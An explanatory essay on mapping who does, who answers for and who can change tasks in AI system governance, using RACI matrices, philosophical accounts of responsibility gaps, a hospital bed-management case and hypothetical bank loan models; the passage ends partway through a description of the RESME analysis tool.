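# Mapping who does, who answers for and who can change what in the governance of AI systems

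## What does a map of responsibilities record?

A responsibility map is a table or diagram that shows, for each task or goal, who does it, who answers for it and who has the power to change the outcome. The most familiar kind is the RACI matrix, a grid of tasks and roles. AI systems make such maps more useful but harder to draw. Many people in several organisations may be involved in one system, from the staff who recorded the data to the person reading the output. A system that learns from examples also has no complete written specification to check its behaviour against.

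Take a clinician who consults a prediction tool while seeing a patient. The tool rates the patient's risk as low, the clinician goes along with it, and the diagnosis turns out to be wrong. Ryan, Porter and colleagues (2024), in *What's my role?*, worked through a case like this, using a tool that predicts complications of diabetes, and judged that the clinician would probably be the one to face the blame. Yet the error may have started in records that staff at other clinics kept over many years, and which the developer then used to train the tool. The clinician is free to reject a prediction, but can neither retrain the tool nor repair the records, and may not understand the tool well enough to know when to reject it. A simplified map of the case looks like this:

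| Task | Doer | Answerable party | Power to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping the records that later train the tool | Staff at many clinics | Nobody identified | Staff, for their own entries; the developer, when preparing the data |
| Training and testing the tool | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Producing the prediction | The tool | Nobody identified | Developer |
| Making the diagnosis | Clinician | Clinician | Clinician, for this decision only |

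The diagnosis depends on the three rows above the clinician's, and the clinician appears in none of them, although the clinician's own row looks complete.

### Doing, answering and being able to change

The doer is the person, group or system that carries out the task. If the task or goal fails, the answerable party must explain why and bear the consequences. Power to change means the real ability to stop a system or alter it or its data, directly or by an order that others will obey.

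In a one-person workshop, the same person does the work, answers for it and can change how it is done. Dividing the work separates these roles. A hospital director answers for a service without treating anybody in it. A database engineer may be able to change a model's inputs in an afternoon, although no document makes the engineer answerable for what the model does. A prediction tool only performs a task. It cannot answer for the result, since it cannot explain itself to a patient's family or pay them compensation. The clinician answers for the diagnosis because they are the last person to handle it, whether or not they were the one who could have changed it.

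Being answerable is also different from being at fault. Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility* (2024), borrows an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams in which a lorry driver runs over a child through bad luck, without any negligence. Kiener argues that the driver still owes the family an answer, because the driver caused the harm and had an obligation to guard against harm of that type. The answer can be short, consisting of an acknowledgement, an account of the precautions and perhaps an apology. Most philosophers do not count this as genuine moral responsibility, and Kiener admits that the argument for doing so is not conclusive. The distinction is still useful in a map of responsibilities, because people can be listed in the "answerable" column, and so be committed to giving an account, without settling whether they will deserve blame.

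Organisations can make serious mistakes in assigning responsibility, as *Unravelling responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2025) points out. The person nearest to the harm is often the easiest to sue, and so may be held liable for failures that began far upstream. The paper calls this person a "liability sink", and one of its main examples is clinicians who rely on AI recommendations. A related problem is nominal responsibility, where someone is responsible on paper but lacks the authority or means to intervene.

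### Four senses of "responsible"

Much of the confusion in arguments about who is responsible comes from the word "responsible". Porter and colleagues analyse the sentence "Actor A is responsible for Occurrence O" part by part. The actor may be an individual, an institution or an AI system. The occurrence may be a decision, an action, an omission or a consequence such as an injury. They mark an AI system's decisions, actions and omissions with an asterisk to distinguish them from human ones. "Is responsible for" has four senses (causal, role, legal and moral), which they adapt from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart.

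They illustrate all four with an invented accident at sea. An operator on shore is steering a crewless cargo ship by remote control and sees that it is heading for a crewed vessel. Before the operator can act, the connection drops and the ship switches to autonomous operation. But it is raining heavily, salt covers the camera lenses, and the collision-avoidance system cannot classify the obstacle in time. The ships collide and several of the other vessel's crew die.

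**Causal responsibility** means being a cause of what happened, though not necessarily the main one. Porter and colleagues suggest a test from legal theory under which a cause is a necessary element of a set of conditions that together suffice for the result. The owner's neglect of the cameras meets this test. Dirty lenses alone would have hurt nobody, but without them the other conditions (lost connection, bad weather and a classifier that fails on badly degraded images) may not have been enough to produce the collision.

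**Role-responsibility** covers the tasks and duties that come with a position. In the scenario, the ship's owner has a legal duty to ensure that the cameras are properly maintained. The collision-avoidance system also has a role, classifying obstacles, but this is only a task. Under this framework, AI systems cannot have legal duties, because no legal system treats them as persons, or moral duties, because they cannot choose to act differently.

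**Legal liability** means exposure to punishment or to a claim for compensation. For negligence in common-law countries, a claimant has to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the harm, and that the harm fell within the scope of the duty. Porter and colleagues imagine a lawyer for the dead seafarers winning a product liability claim against the ship's manufacturer. Who is held liable may depend on which failure is easiest to prove. Porter and colleagues remark that claimants would be tempted to build their case around the cameras, because tracing the collision-avoidance system's failure to a particular person or company could be extremely complicated.

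**Moral responsibility** has two levels. An event is attributable to someone who caused it, could practically have chosen not to, and could reasonably have foreseen the result. That person is also accountable, meaning they deserve blame, if they fell short of a moral duty or an expected standard of care. The failure to steer away is not attributable to the remote operator, who had no working connection. Failing to alert the other vessel could be attributable to the operator if they had a way to do it.

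The power to change an outcome is not one of these four senses, which is a good reason to give it its own column. It appears in Porter and colleagues' scheme only indirectly, as the condition that a person could practically have done otherwise. If a map shows that a party is answerable for an outcome it has no power to change, readers can see before anything goes wrong that it may be unfair to blame that party later.

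### What can be known beforehand

A map made in advance can record little with certainty except role-responsibility. Ryan and colleagues expect a forward-looking model to contain tasks, moral obligations such as those in a code of conduct, and legal duties. Causal responsibility, liability and moral responsibility for a harm belong in backward-looking models, because no one can have caused a harm or be liable for it until it occurs.

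Analysts should still speculate. They can suppose that a warning comes late or that training data has gaps, and follow the effects through the map to see who would be left to deal with them. Careful analysts label the resulting entries as hypotheses.

The senses of responsibility also depend on one another, so mapping them in advance has some value after an accident. Porter and colleagues treat causal responsibility as necessary for both liability and moral attributability, a legal duty as necessary for liability, and a moral duty or standard as necessary for moral accountability. None of these conditions is sufficient. Identifying the person whose job it was therefore does not settle whether that person is to blame, and identifying a cause settles even less.

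However, causation and liability are less closely linked than the scheme implies. An employer can be liable for an employee's wrong even, as Ryan and colleagues note, without having helped cause it. Someone must have caused the harm, but that need not be the party who is liable. A map with a single box marked "responsible" would not show whether a party caused the harm, is liable for it, or both.

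### Two things that go by the name of "gap"

In a responsibility map, a gap is a task nobody does, an outcome nobody answers for, or a party who answers for an outcome without the power to change it. Reassignment can close the gap. If nobody checks the quality of the patient records, a manager can give someone the job, along with the time and access to do it. If the clinician answers for errors that only the developer can correct, the hospital can negotiate a contract that makes the developer answer for them, or obtain the right to demand corrections.

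Philosophers use "responsibility gap" for a problem that reassigning responsibilities may not fix. The phrase comes from *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004), which begins with an ordinary rule about machines. An operator who has the manual knows what the device will do, and so takes over control of it from the manufacturer. The operator is then responsible for the consequences if the device behaves as specified, and the manufacturer is responsible if it has a flaw. The rule rests on the principle that people are responsible only for what they can control, and control requires being able to predict what the machine will do.

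Machines that learn undermine this. One of Matthias's examples is an elevator system that adjusts itself to the traffic in an office tower. It learns by trial and error while carrying passengers, so it cannot work without some errors. One day it strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the executive misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the elevator had changed its own parameters since leaving the factory. The operator gave no faulty command. Matthias concludes that in a growing class of cases "nobody has enough control over the machine's actions" to take responsibility for them, and that holding someone responsible anyway would be unjust. The argument is strongest for systems that keep learning in use. It is weaker for a tool whose parameters stay fixed after testing, although Matthias holds that even a fixed neural network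 is a black box whose contents people can only infer from its behaviour.

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, reply that there are no responsibility gaps. A gap would exist only if blame were fitting but no human could bear it, and they think the cases people cite fail one of these conditions. Some harms are accidents, for which no blame is due. In the other cases, people are indirectly to blame. A drunk person may have no control over what they do, but they had control when they started drinking. Likewise, designers, manufacturers or regulators may have no control over a machine when it does harm and still be to blame for what they did or allowed earlier.

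On their view, there is instead a "control gap", in which the control that an artificial agent exercises falls short of the moral control it ought to have or imitate. This gap exposes people to unacceptable risk whether or not anybody deserves blame, so there is a duty to close it. Their proposed remedies include safety engineering and human control that is more than a formality.

This reply is strong against the claim that nobody can ever be to blame, but less conclusive about any given case, because indirect blame requires an earlier moment when some identifiable person had both enough control and enough knowledge. Matthias partly anticipated the reply. In a footnote to the elevator example, he allows that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such elevators without proper warning of the dangers, but he treats this as a separate matter and adds that there may have been no safer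 system to choose. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether blame for the earlier decision counts as blame for the later harm.

The dispute continues. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) describes positions ranging from "fatalists", who hold that the gap is irresolvable, to "deflationists", who think existing institutions can absorb the remaining uncertainty. It puts Matthias among the fatalists, which is a little unfair because Matthias's paper ends by calling for changes in moral practice and legislation.

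Writing a name in an empty cell of the map does not make it fair to blame that person. If nobody could have foreseen or prevented what a system did, that person's responsibility is only nominal. But a map can direct attention to earlier decisions, such as who approves the system and who can hold it back, while those decisions are still open.

### What people use a map for

In planning, a team draws the map before the system goes into service and looks for duties that nobody has or nobody could carry out. Porter and colleagues suggest that designers use their framework to check whether they are asking too much of the human operator. On the crewless ship, such a check might have shown that everything depended on clean cameras just when the person on shore could no longer help.

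Auditors can also use the responsibility map. Makers and operators of safety-critical systems commonly prepare a safety case, a reasoned justification that the system is acceptably safe for a defined use, which a regulator may then examine. Ryan and colleagues propose including the map in the safety case as evidence of due diligence. They argue that such evidence matters more for AI than for older technology because engineers have not yet agreed on good practice for building safe machine learning. The map proves only that someone assigned the work, so an auditor still has to check whether the work was done and whether the people named had the access they needed.

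During an incident, the power-to-change column matters first, and its entries can go out of date within seconds. The ship's remote operator had full authority to alter course right up to the collision, but could not use it once the connection was lost. A map meant for emergencies therefore needs to include a second way to prevent harm, such as another person who can stop the system or a way to warn those in danger.

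After harm, investigators can work through the senses of responsibility in order. Porter and colleagues begin with the event and its causes, then add roles, then possible liability, then moral responsibility. They mention that NHS England advises people investigating patient-safety incidents to avoid the word "cause" because of its association with blame. They think investigators can keep the word if they remember how little it establishes on its own. In the opening case, the clinician, the people who kept the records and the developer who trained a tool on them were all causes of the wrong diagnosis.

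## What kinds of gap and overlap can it show?

A blank cell is the easiest problem to find on a responsibility map, but many problems can exist even when every cell is filled. In *Models for Responsibility Assignment* (2007), the software engineer Ian Sommerville listed six weaknesses in how organisations assign responsibility. Each can lead to someone not carrying out a duty, which can cause a larger system of people and machines to fail.

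### Six weaknesses

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a bank buys an AI model to screen loan applications. All six weaknesses could arise there.

**An unassigned responsibility** is a critical task that nobody has been given. Sommerville thinks this is most common when designers consider only what normally happens. The bank might have staff to run the model and staff to hear appeals, but nobody to decide what happens to pending applications if the supplier withdraws the model overnight. *Responsibility Modelling for Resilience* (Baxter and Sommerville, 2011) describes a real example from the flood plans for Carlisle, a city in northern England, where a diagram of the evacuation plan revealed that no agency had the job of collecting information about evacuees. When several agencies work together, each may know about a task but assume that another has it. To find such gaps, an analyst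 asks who does each task and who takes over when something goes wrong.

**A duplicated responsibility** is one that two or more parties each believe is theirs and act on. This wastes effort, and if the parties understand the responsibility differently, their records may also conflict. One team at the bank might replace a missing income with zero while another fills in the average, so the model treats two identical applicants differently. On a map, duplication usually appears as a partial overlap between two differently named tasks, so the analyst has to look at what each task involves.

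**An uncommunicated responsibility** is assigned to a role on paper, but nobody has told the person in that role. The bank's policy might require the "model owner" to read a monthly report on the model's errors, but the head of lending might not know that they are the model owner. Going through the map in a meeting with the people named on it can reveal this.

**A misassigned responsibility** belongs to someone without the competence or resources for it. The bank could tell a loan officer to check the model's refusals for discrimination, but provide no training in statistics and no figures for different groups of applicants. Baxter and Sommerville add that people often find a workaround, so a misassigned responsibility is sometimes still carried out.

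**Responsibility overload** occurs when a person could manage each duty alone but not all of them together. Exceptions are a common cause, because they arrive on top of ordinary work. An employee who can review twenty doubtful applications a day might face two hundred on the day the model malfunctions, along with calls from angry customers. To find overload, the analyst has to compare maps of several processes and add up what each person is supposed to do, because a map of one process will not show it.

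**Responsibility fragility** means that a critical duty has a holder but no backup. It matters most when the task cannot wait. For example, the only engineer at the bank who knows how to restore the previous version of the model might be on a long flight.

Only unassigned and duplicated responsibilities are gaps or overlaps in the plain sense. When a responsibility is uncommunicated, misassigned or overloaded, there is a name in the right cell, but the task may still go undone. Fragility is the lack of a useful overlap. Baxter and Sommerville point out that backups for important duties can make a system more resilient if they know how and when to act. If the bank trained a second engineer without deciding who acts first, it might fix the fragility but create a duplication.

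Baxter and Sommerville add a seventh weakness, conflicting responsibilities, in which one person's roles have competing demands. Their example is a project manager who has to deliver a system on time and within budget, and also assure everyone that the developers built and tested it rigorously. Someone who had to both launch an AI product by a fixed date and approve its safety tests would have the same problem.

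### Making something happen and answering for it

Sommerville distinguishes two kinds of responsibility. **Causal responsibility** is the job of making something happen or preventing something undesirable. **Consequential responsibility** lies with whoever gets the blame or credit for the result. On a responsibility map, the doer has causal responsibility and the answerable party has consequential responsibility. Porter and colleagues use "causal responsibility" differently, to mean having contributed to an event that has already happened, whereas Sommerville means a job that a manager can assign in advance.

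Software can do such a job. Sommerville's diagrams include databases among the "agents", with the task of supplying information to staff. But only a person, a role or an organisation can have consequential responsibility, because "automated components cannot be blamed". The prediction tool in the clinic cannot have it either, so an organisation that gives a task to software still needs to decide who will answer for the result.

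Statements of consequential responsibility tend to be broad. "The security officer is responsible for all aspects of building security" establishes who will be blamed after a burglary, but it doesn't assign anyone a task. Sommerville therefore restates it as goals, such as keeping unauthorised people out of controlled areas, and breaks these into sub-goals, such as running an identification system. Each goal needs evidence that someone has met it, perhaps entry logs or reports of unlocked doors. The goals eventually lead to processes that a particular person carries out, such as a janitor checking every two hours outside working hours that the doors are locked. "The head of lending is responsible for fair decisions" would need to be broken down in the same way before anybody at the bank could check it.

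Whoever answers for a goal also answers for the processes that serve it, unless the organisation explicitly arranges otherwise. They are not automatically to blame if the goal is not met. If the janitor made every check and an intruder still got in, the fault may lie with whoever designed or approved the procedure.

A person can also delegate a task and remain answerable for it. Ramduny-Ellis and Dix, in *Modelling in Practice* (2006), complain that people too often assume that passing on the work also passes on the blame. They cite the inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash in London. Railtrack, which then managed Britain's rail infrastructure, pointed to the reputable experts it employed, but the inquiry still held it at least partly responsible for failings in the track and signals.

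Someone who delegates a task but stays answerable for it takes on the new task of checking the work. Ramduny-Ellis and Dix observe that this checking is hardest to keep up when the work is usually good. Suppose a help desk passes callers on to an expert. If the expert fails half of them, the help desk has an obvious reason to follow up each call, but if the expert fails only one in a hundred, following up seems pointless and staff may stop. The bank's staff could easily stop checking a model that is nearly always right for the same reason.

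Some diagrams combine the two kinds of responsibility. In *Responsibility Modelling* (2011), Lock, Sommerville and Storer define a responsibility as a duty that covers both carrying out an activity and being accountable for it, and they use a single kind of line to connect an agent to a responsibility. Their diagrams are simpler, but a reader cannot tell from the line whether the agent does the work or answers for it. When Ryan and colleagues adapted Lock's notation for AI systems, they restored the distinction by labelling each line with a type of responsibility.

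### Who judges the work and who manages the worker

Sommerville argues that if a person is responsible for something, some authority must be able to decide whether they have done it properly. This authority may be an individual, an organisation or society at large. Because authorities are assigned to responsibilities and managers to people, a worker's manager may have no say over one of the worker's duties, which can cause two problems.

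One gap is responsibility without authority, where a person has to achieve something but cannot give orders to the people whose work it depends on. Sommerville's example is a public-sector manager who must reduce a department's costs although a central office makes all the staffing decisions. At the bank, the head of lending might answer for discriminatory refusals while the IT department decides whether to retrain the model. The clinician with the prediction tool was in a similar position. Sommerville is mainly concerned with authority over people, but the power to change an AI system also depends on access to the system itself.

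The other problem is conflicting authorities. Nurses have to update patient records, and the hospital's records manager may be the authority for that duty. But the nurses report to a nursing manager, who cares mainly about clinical work. When the two managers' demands compete, the nurses may well put their own manager first and leave the records for later. Sommerville says this is common wherever duties cut across an organisation's structure. The same conflict could easily arise in an AI project, for instance if engineers have to document training data for the risk department but report to a product manager with a launch date.

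Sommerville tests for both problems by comparing the authority structure with the management structure. For each responsibility, the analyst notes the authority, who judges whether the holder has carried it out, then traces the holder's line of management on the organisation chart. If the authority is not on that line, the analyst asks whether the authority can still get the work done and whether the holder is receiving incompatible instructions.

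### The hospital that hid its beds

Sommerville applied these ideas to a British hospital where researchers had watched staff at work and talked to them. The hospital had to find beds for a constant stream of planned and emergency patients, and it often postponed routine surgery to make room. It also faced financial penalties for missing national waiting-time targets, so a patient who had waited months for treatment of an ingrowing toenail might get a bed before someone who needed more urgent surgery.

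The bed manager answered for placing incoming patients. An admissions secretary allocated the beds, using a database of which ones were free, and ward nurses updated the database when a patient left or moved. An administrator, the directorate manager, was the authority for bed management as a whole. A responsibility map of the arrangement would look roughly like this:

| Task | Doer | Answerable party | Power to change |
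|---|---|---|---|
| Recording that a bed is free | Ward nurses | Bed manager, by default | Ward nurses; their nursing managers, by instruction |
| Allocating a free bed | Admissions secretary | Bed manager | Admissions secretary; directorate manager, by instruction |
| Finding a bed when the database shows none | Bed manager | Bed manager | Bed manager and directorate manager, with clinical staff |

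The database was rarely accurate, but this usually did not matter. If it showed six free beds and there were really five or seven, the next patient still got one. When it showed none, the bed manager did not trust the figure and took over the search. She telephoned the wards, renegotiated planned admissions and, in extreme cases, walked around the hospital looking for empty beds.

The errors had two causes. Nurses put patients before paperwork, so they often updated the database late and sometimes forgot. They also left it out of date on purpose. They often knew the people waiting for planned operations from earlier stays, and knew how much a new knee would mean to an elderly patient and how distressing a cancellation would be. So when another patient went home, a nurse might leave the bed marked as occupied until the expected patient arrived.

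This case shows several weaknesses. The nurses faced conflicting authorities, because the directorate manager had authority over releasing beds but the nurses reported, through their own managers, to the nursing director. The two senior managers were on the same level in separate branches of the hospital, so the directorate manager could not order the nurses to put the database first. The bed manager answered for a process that relied on records she could not make anyone keep. The late updates look like overload, since patients needed attention when the nurses should have been updating the database. The deliberate delays came from the nurses' conflicting responsibilities to the database and to the patient.

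The arrangement also looks fragile, because Sommerville's diagram names only the bed manager to check the wards when the database shows no beds. The diagram may have missed a backup. *Vignette 3*, a fieldwork note based on a 2002 hospital study by Clarke and colleagues, describes a directorate manager going over bed availability with the sister in charge of a ward. Every task had someone to do it, so anyone looking only for blank cells would have found nothing wrong.

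### Why better software would not have solved it

Sommerville considered a more dependable database but concluded that keeping it accurate was almost certainly impossible, because the causes of the errors were mostly not technical. This conclusion may be too pessimistic about forgotten updates, since a quicker way to enter them could have reduced the number forgotten. It is more convincing for the beds that nurses deliberately kept back. Sensors could report an empty bed without a nurse's help, but installing them would settle the conflict in favour of the administrators. The nurses would still feel a duty to the patient with the bad knee but could no longer act on it by keeping a bed back.

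Whether a bed is available is also partly a matter of judgement. *Vignette 3* describes a board on the ward with a metal slot for each bed. A card placed diagonally meant the patient was due to leave but was still waiting for, say, a physiotherapist or social services. Counting patients would miss this. Even a manager who understood the diagonal cards had to ask the sister when those patients were likely to go.

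*Implementing an artificial intelligence command centre in the NHS* (Johnson, McCrorie and colleagues, 2024) is a more recent study of a hospital with far better technology. Bradford Royal Infirmary, an 800-bed hospital in northern England, opened a command centre in November 2019. Up to 30 staff worked there in front of eight large screens, with software that raised alerts about patient safety and delays. The study drew on 72 hours of observation and interviews with 15 of the hospital's staff. Records were still often late or incomplete, and staff had to check several systems against each other and against what the wards told them. Some frontline staff felt watched, and some problems were hard to act on because the wards regarded them as their own business.

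This is only weak evidence about the effect of the software, because the pandemic arrived a few months after the centre opened and the hospital chosen for comparison copied parts of the scheme. Data quality mostly got worse after the launch, which the researchers attribute to the pandemic. Still, the tension between central and local control clearly continued after the technology was introduced. Johnson and colleagues report that staff were positive about the centre but credited its benefits to how they had adapted to the technology rather than to the technology itself.

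### Why the staff were content

The bed manager in Sommerville's study had been a nurse herself. She knew that nurses held beds back, and she did not see the inaccurate database as a problem. If she found an empty bed that the database showed as occupied, she discussed with the ward nurses whether to release it rather than overruling them. Even the hospital's administrators recognised that this was often the best way to balance patients' needs against administrative ones.

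Ramduny-Ellis and Dix call this kind of system "self-healing". The staff failed to keep accurate records, but they knew other ways to find a bed and felt responsible for finding one. Ramduny-Ellis and Dix contrast this with the railway culture they see in the Ladbroke Grove report, in which people took care to show they had done their own part and lost sight of the overall aim.

However, Sommerville's evidence that the arrangement worked is mainly the opinion of the people who ran it, with no figures on how long patients waited or what happened to them. When the nurses saved a bed for a patient they knew, they withheld it from one they had never met, whose need may have been just as urgent. That patient probably did not know about the practice and could hardly object to it.

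### Treating a mismatch as a question

Sommerville's comparison of authority and management correctly identified the nurses' position as a mismatch, but it could not show whether the hospital should do anything about it. Making the nurses report to the directorate manager would have aligned the two structures, but clinical judgement would have lost some of its protection from administrative pressure. A mismatch on a map is a reason to ask how people cope with it in practice, and sometimes they cope well.

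Sommerville lists questions for this purpose and says they have no right or wrong answers. They include who handles exceptions, what happens when the holder of a duty is unavailable, and how people with related tasks (such as allocating and releasing beds) keep each other informed. In one of Sommerville's simpler examples, the treasurer of an investment club, Alan, manages the cash account, and the club has nobody to take over if he falls ill. Its members may decide to accept that risk, but they will then have considered it instead of leaving it to chance.

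Answering such questions requires knowing how the work is done. Ramduny-Ellis and Dix planned to draw detailed responsibility models of a well-known failure at the London Ambulance Service. They had to give up because the inquiry report, although it criticised many people, said too little about how the work was actually done. An analyst who relied on the bed hospital's paperwork would probably have learned that nurses were supposed to update the database, but little about why they sometimes chose not to.

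The answer can also change when the technology does. Suppose the hospital trains an AI model on its bed database to predict when beds will become free. The bed manager knew that some "occupied" beds were empty, and why. The model would learn only from the recorded times, which overstate how long those beds were full, so the nurses' white lies would affect decisions about other patients. To prevent this, the nurses would have to tell the developer about the practice, and it would have to be somebody's job to ask them.

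## How is a responsibility matrix filled in and checked?

The hospital would probably add a row to a RACI matrix to make it somebody's job to ask the nurses. The letters stand for Responsible, Accountable, Consulted and Informed. Each row is a task, each column is a role, and each cell contains one or more of the letters or stays empty. The matrix has no known inventor. According to *What Is RACI?*, a guide from the software company microTOOL, organisations have used such tables since the 1950s, originally calling them "linear responsibility charts".

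### The four letters

Smith and Erwin, in *Role & Responsibility Charting (RACI)*, a guide for managers, define the letters as follows:

- **Responsible (R)** is the doer, who completes the task. Several people can share this role.
- **Accountable (A)** is the answerable party, who also has the authority to say yes or no and to veto.
- **Consulted (C)** is someone who must give their views before the decision, in a two-way conversation.
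- **Informed (I)** is someone who hears about the decision afterwards.

C and I differ mainly in timing. An ethics manager with a C beside "approve the new model" can object before customers use the model, while one with an I learns about the model when it is already running.

Their first rule is that each task must have "one, but only one" A. If a task has no A, nobody faces any personal consequence when the work isn't done. If it has two, each may leave the work to the other.

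Not everyone uses the letters the same way. The University of California, San Francisco's *Roles and Responsibility Matrix (RACI Chart)* requires an R on every row and discourages having more than one, suggesting a lower-case "r" instead. Goujon (2026), in *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems*, puts two As on one row of a matrix for governing AI agents to show that two people must sign before a new policy takes effect. Other versions of RACI add letters for people who support or verify the work. These conventions are all valid, but two companies that exchange matrices without a key could easily misread each other's.

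### Filling it in

Smith and Erwin recommend starting with a process that has a large impact and will not change soon. They suggest listing 10 to 25 activities, because a shorter list usually means the process is too narrow and a longer one usually means it is too broad.

Each activity should start with a precise verb. "Attend meetings" is too vague, and so is "oversee the model" for an AI system, because two people could both believe they were overseeing it while neither looked at its errors. "Compare refusal rates across age groups every month" is better because anyone can check whether it happened.

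The columns should contain roles rather than names, so that the matrix stays valid when people leave. The roles can include outsiders such as suppliers and customers. The group then assigns the Rs, decides who has each A, and adds the Cs and Is. Smith and Erwin think that four to ten people is ideal for this meeting and that a draft list of activities shortens it considerably. Afterwards, everyone who appears in the matrix but missed the meeting gets a copy and can ask for changes.

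Discussing a responsibility matrix matters as much as completing it. Smith and Erwin distinguish what a person thinks their job is, what others expect of them, and what they actually do. A manager who fills in the matrix alone records only their own expectations. In a meeting, the head of lending may learn that everyone else expected them to be reading the monthly error reports.

The group checks the finished matrix by reading it across and down. Each row shows whether a task lacks an R or an A. Many Rs in a row may mean that the task needs splitting, and many Cs may slow the decision more than the extra advice is worth. Each column shows how much one role has to do. Someone with many Rs may be unable to keep up, and someone with many As could perhaps pass some of them to a lower level. Someone whose column has no empty cells may not need to be involved in everything.

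### A bank where software makes the decision

Pitkäranta and Pitkäranta (2025), in *HADA*, published a complete RACI matrix for an AI system that grants or refuses short-term loans. HADA is a software design in which each human role, such as auditor or customer, has its own AI agent to talk to. A controlling agent passes requests between them. Pitkäranta and Pitkäranta tried it in a simulated retail bank, where a simple decision-tree model, trained on a public set of 614 loan applications, made the decisions. This is their matrix:

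| Activity | Chief credit officer | Business manager | Data scientist | Customer | Audit manager | Ethics manager | HADA software |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the bank's quarterly targets | A, R | I | I | | I | I | I |
| Setting the AI tools' optimisation target | A | R | I | | | | I |
| Optimising the AI tools for business targets | I | C | A, R | | | | I |
| Approving deployment of an AI tool | I | A, R | C | | I | I | C |
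| Individual loan decision | | A | | C | | | R |
| Auditing a specific loan decision | I | I | C | I | A, R | I | C |
| Handling an ethics concern about an AI tool | I | I | C | | I | A, R | C |
| Creating work assignments (tickets) | I | C | C | I | C | C | A, R |

Every row has an R and exactly one A, so the matrix passes the standard check. In the row for an individual loan decision, the software makes the decision (R), the business manager answers for the result (A) and the bank consults the customer (C). No employee has an R, a C or an I in that row.

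The last row is a problem because HADA both creates the work assignments and answers for them, and software can do work but cannot bear consequences. If a customer complained and HADA failed to create a ticket for the ethics manager, someone at the bank would have to explain why, and the matrix does not identify that person. Goujon's matrix has a similar cell, in which a software "mediator" both detects deadlocks between AI agents and answers for that detection. Anyone checking a matrix for an AI system should therefore look at who or what holds each A, as well as counting the As.

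Pitkäranta and Pitkäranta also list each role's privileges in the system, in a table that does not quite match the matrix. The chief credit officer has final sign-off on new deployments in the list of privileges but is only informed about them in the matrix. The business manager answers for every individual loan decision but has privileges only to edit targets, approve or reject versions of the model, and view performance figures, not to overturn a single refusal.

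The test scenario exposed another weakness in the matrix. The bank changed its aim from winning customers to reducing credit losses, and the data scientist found that adding applicants' postcodes to the model helped. Postcodes are closely related to local income, so they can introduce a hidden bias. In the script, nobody at the bank noticed until a customer complained. The audit manager then examined the decision, and the ethics manager removed the postcode. The ethics manager has no letter in the row for optimising the model and only an I in the row for deployment. A C in either row would have given them a chance to object before the model affected anyone.

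Pitkäranta and Pitkäranta argue that calling on specialists only when needed balances speed against oversight. They describe the matrix as only one example of such an arrangement. Their trial followed a script, so it is evidence that the duties can fit together but not that busy employees would carry them out.

### Adding a column for power

Smith and Erwin insist that "authority must accompany accountability", but a RACI matrix has no place to record whether it does. The person marked A (accountable) is supposed to have a veto but may be unable to use it.

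The following hypothetical example shows what an extra column adds. A bank buys its loan model from a vendor. Its data scientists configure the model, its loan reviewers deal with applicants, and a credit bureau supplies applicants' credit histories.

| Task | Doer | Answerable party | Power to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set the approval threshold | Data scientists | Credit officer | Data scientists, credit officer, vendor |
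| Correct applicant data | Loan reviewers | Loan reviewers | Credit bureau |
| Retrain the model | Nobody | Credit officer | Vendor |
| Suspend the system | Credit officer, data scientists | Credit officer, data scientists | Credit officer, data scientists |
| Answer complaints | Loan reviewers | Nobody | Loan reviewers, credit officer |

An analyst can apply five tests to this table. Three apply to a whole row and raise at most one flag per task. The other two, which involve power, compare the last two columns name by name, so one task can raise several flags.

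| Test | Flags | Where |
|---|---|---|
| No doer | 1 | Retraining |
| No answerable party | 1 | Complaints |
| Several answerable parties | 1 | Suspension |
| Answerable without power | 2 | Loan reviewers, for applicant data; credit officer, for retraining |
| Power without answerability | 6 | Data scientists and vendor, for the threshold; credit bureau, for applicant data; vendor, for retraining; loan reviewers and credit officer, for complaints |

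A matrix that recorded only who does each task and who answers for it would reveal three of the 11 flags. The other eight appear only if the table also has a column for power. These counts are specific to this example and are not an estimate for real organisations.

Several flags can have one cause. Retraining raises three, because nobody is assigned to do it, the credit officer answers for it but has no power to do it, and the vendor can do it without answering for it. The bank could negotiate a contract that requires the vendor to retrain the model whenever the credit officer orders it. This would give the vendor the job and the credit officer power over it, leaving only the flag for the vendor's power. Complaints also raise three flags, and making the credit officer answerable for them would remove two.

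These two repairs reduce the total from 11 flags to seven. Three of the remaining flags are probably harmless, because they concern people acting on the credit officer's orders: the data scientists when they set the threshold, the vendor when it retrains the model, and the loan reviewers when they answer complaints. People who do the work usually need some power over it, and making each of them answerable for the whole result would be strange. These flags are still worth a brief look because, for example, the data scientists' power would no longer be harmless if they could move the threshold without the credit officer finding out.

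The vendor's power over the threshold is more worrying. A software update could change who gets a loan without anyone at the bank deciding to change that. The bank could remove the vendor's access or require its own approval for every update.

The two flags for applicant data come from a badly defined task. Loan reviewers cannot correct the bureau's records, so it makes little sense for them to answer for that task. They can report a suspected error to the bureau and hold the application until the bureau replies. If the bank redefined the task that way, the reviewers would answer for something they could do. The bureau's duty to correct its own records would need a separate row.

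That leaves the suspension of the system, which has two answerable parties. This could be deliberate, so that someone can always stop the model when the credit officer is away, but each party might also wait for the other to act. The bank could follow the usual RACI rule and make only the credit officer answerable. But if the data scientists kept their power to suspend the system, they would then have power without answerability, which is also a flag.

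A matrix will fail at least one of the five tests if any task has two parties with power to change the outcome. If both are answerable, the task has several answerable parties. If only one is, the other has power without answerability. A matrix avoids every flag only if each task has exactly one party with power over it and that same party is answerable, which leaves nobody with a backup. Trying to remove every flag would therefore make an organisation fragile, so the sensible aim is to be able to explain each one.

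The tests also depend on the entries being true. The row for suspending the system would look the same if the data scientists' passwords had expired, so someone has to check the power column against the access people actually have.

### Checking by computer

Applying five tests to five tasks takes a few minutes, but a large organisation may have hundreds of tasks that depend on one another, and software can help there. Simpson (2017), in *Formalised responsibility modelling for automated socio-technical systems analysis*, developed a program called RESME for this purpose. The analyst draws a network of responsibilities, the actors involved in them and the resources they use or produce. One kind of link means that an actor "holds" a responsibility, and so answers for it. Another means that the responsibility requires the actor, who must take part for it to succeed.

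RESME can then run five analyses:

- **Unassignment** finds responsibilities that have no actor to carry them out and resources that nothing produces.
- **Overload** adds up the responsibilities that require each actor and gives a warning above a chosen limit, which Simpson initially set at four. The analyst can give demanding responsibilities more weight.
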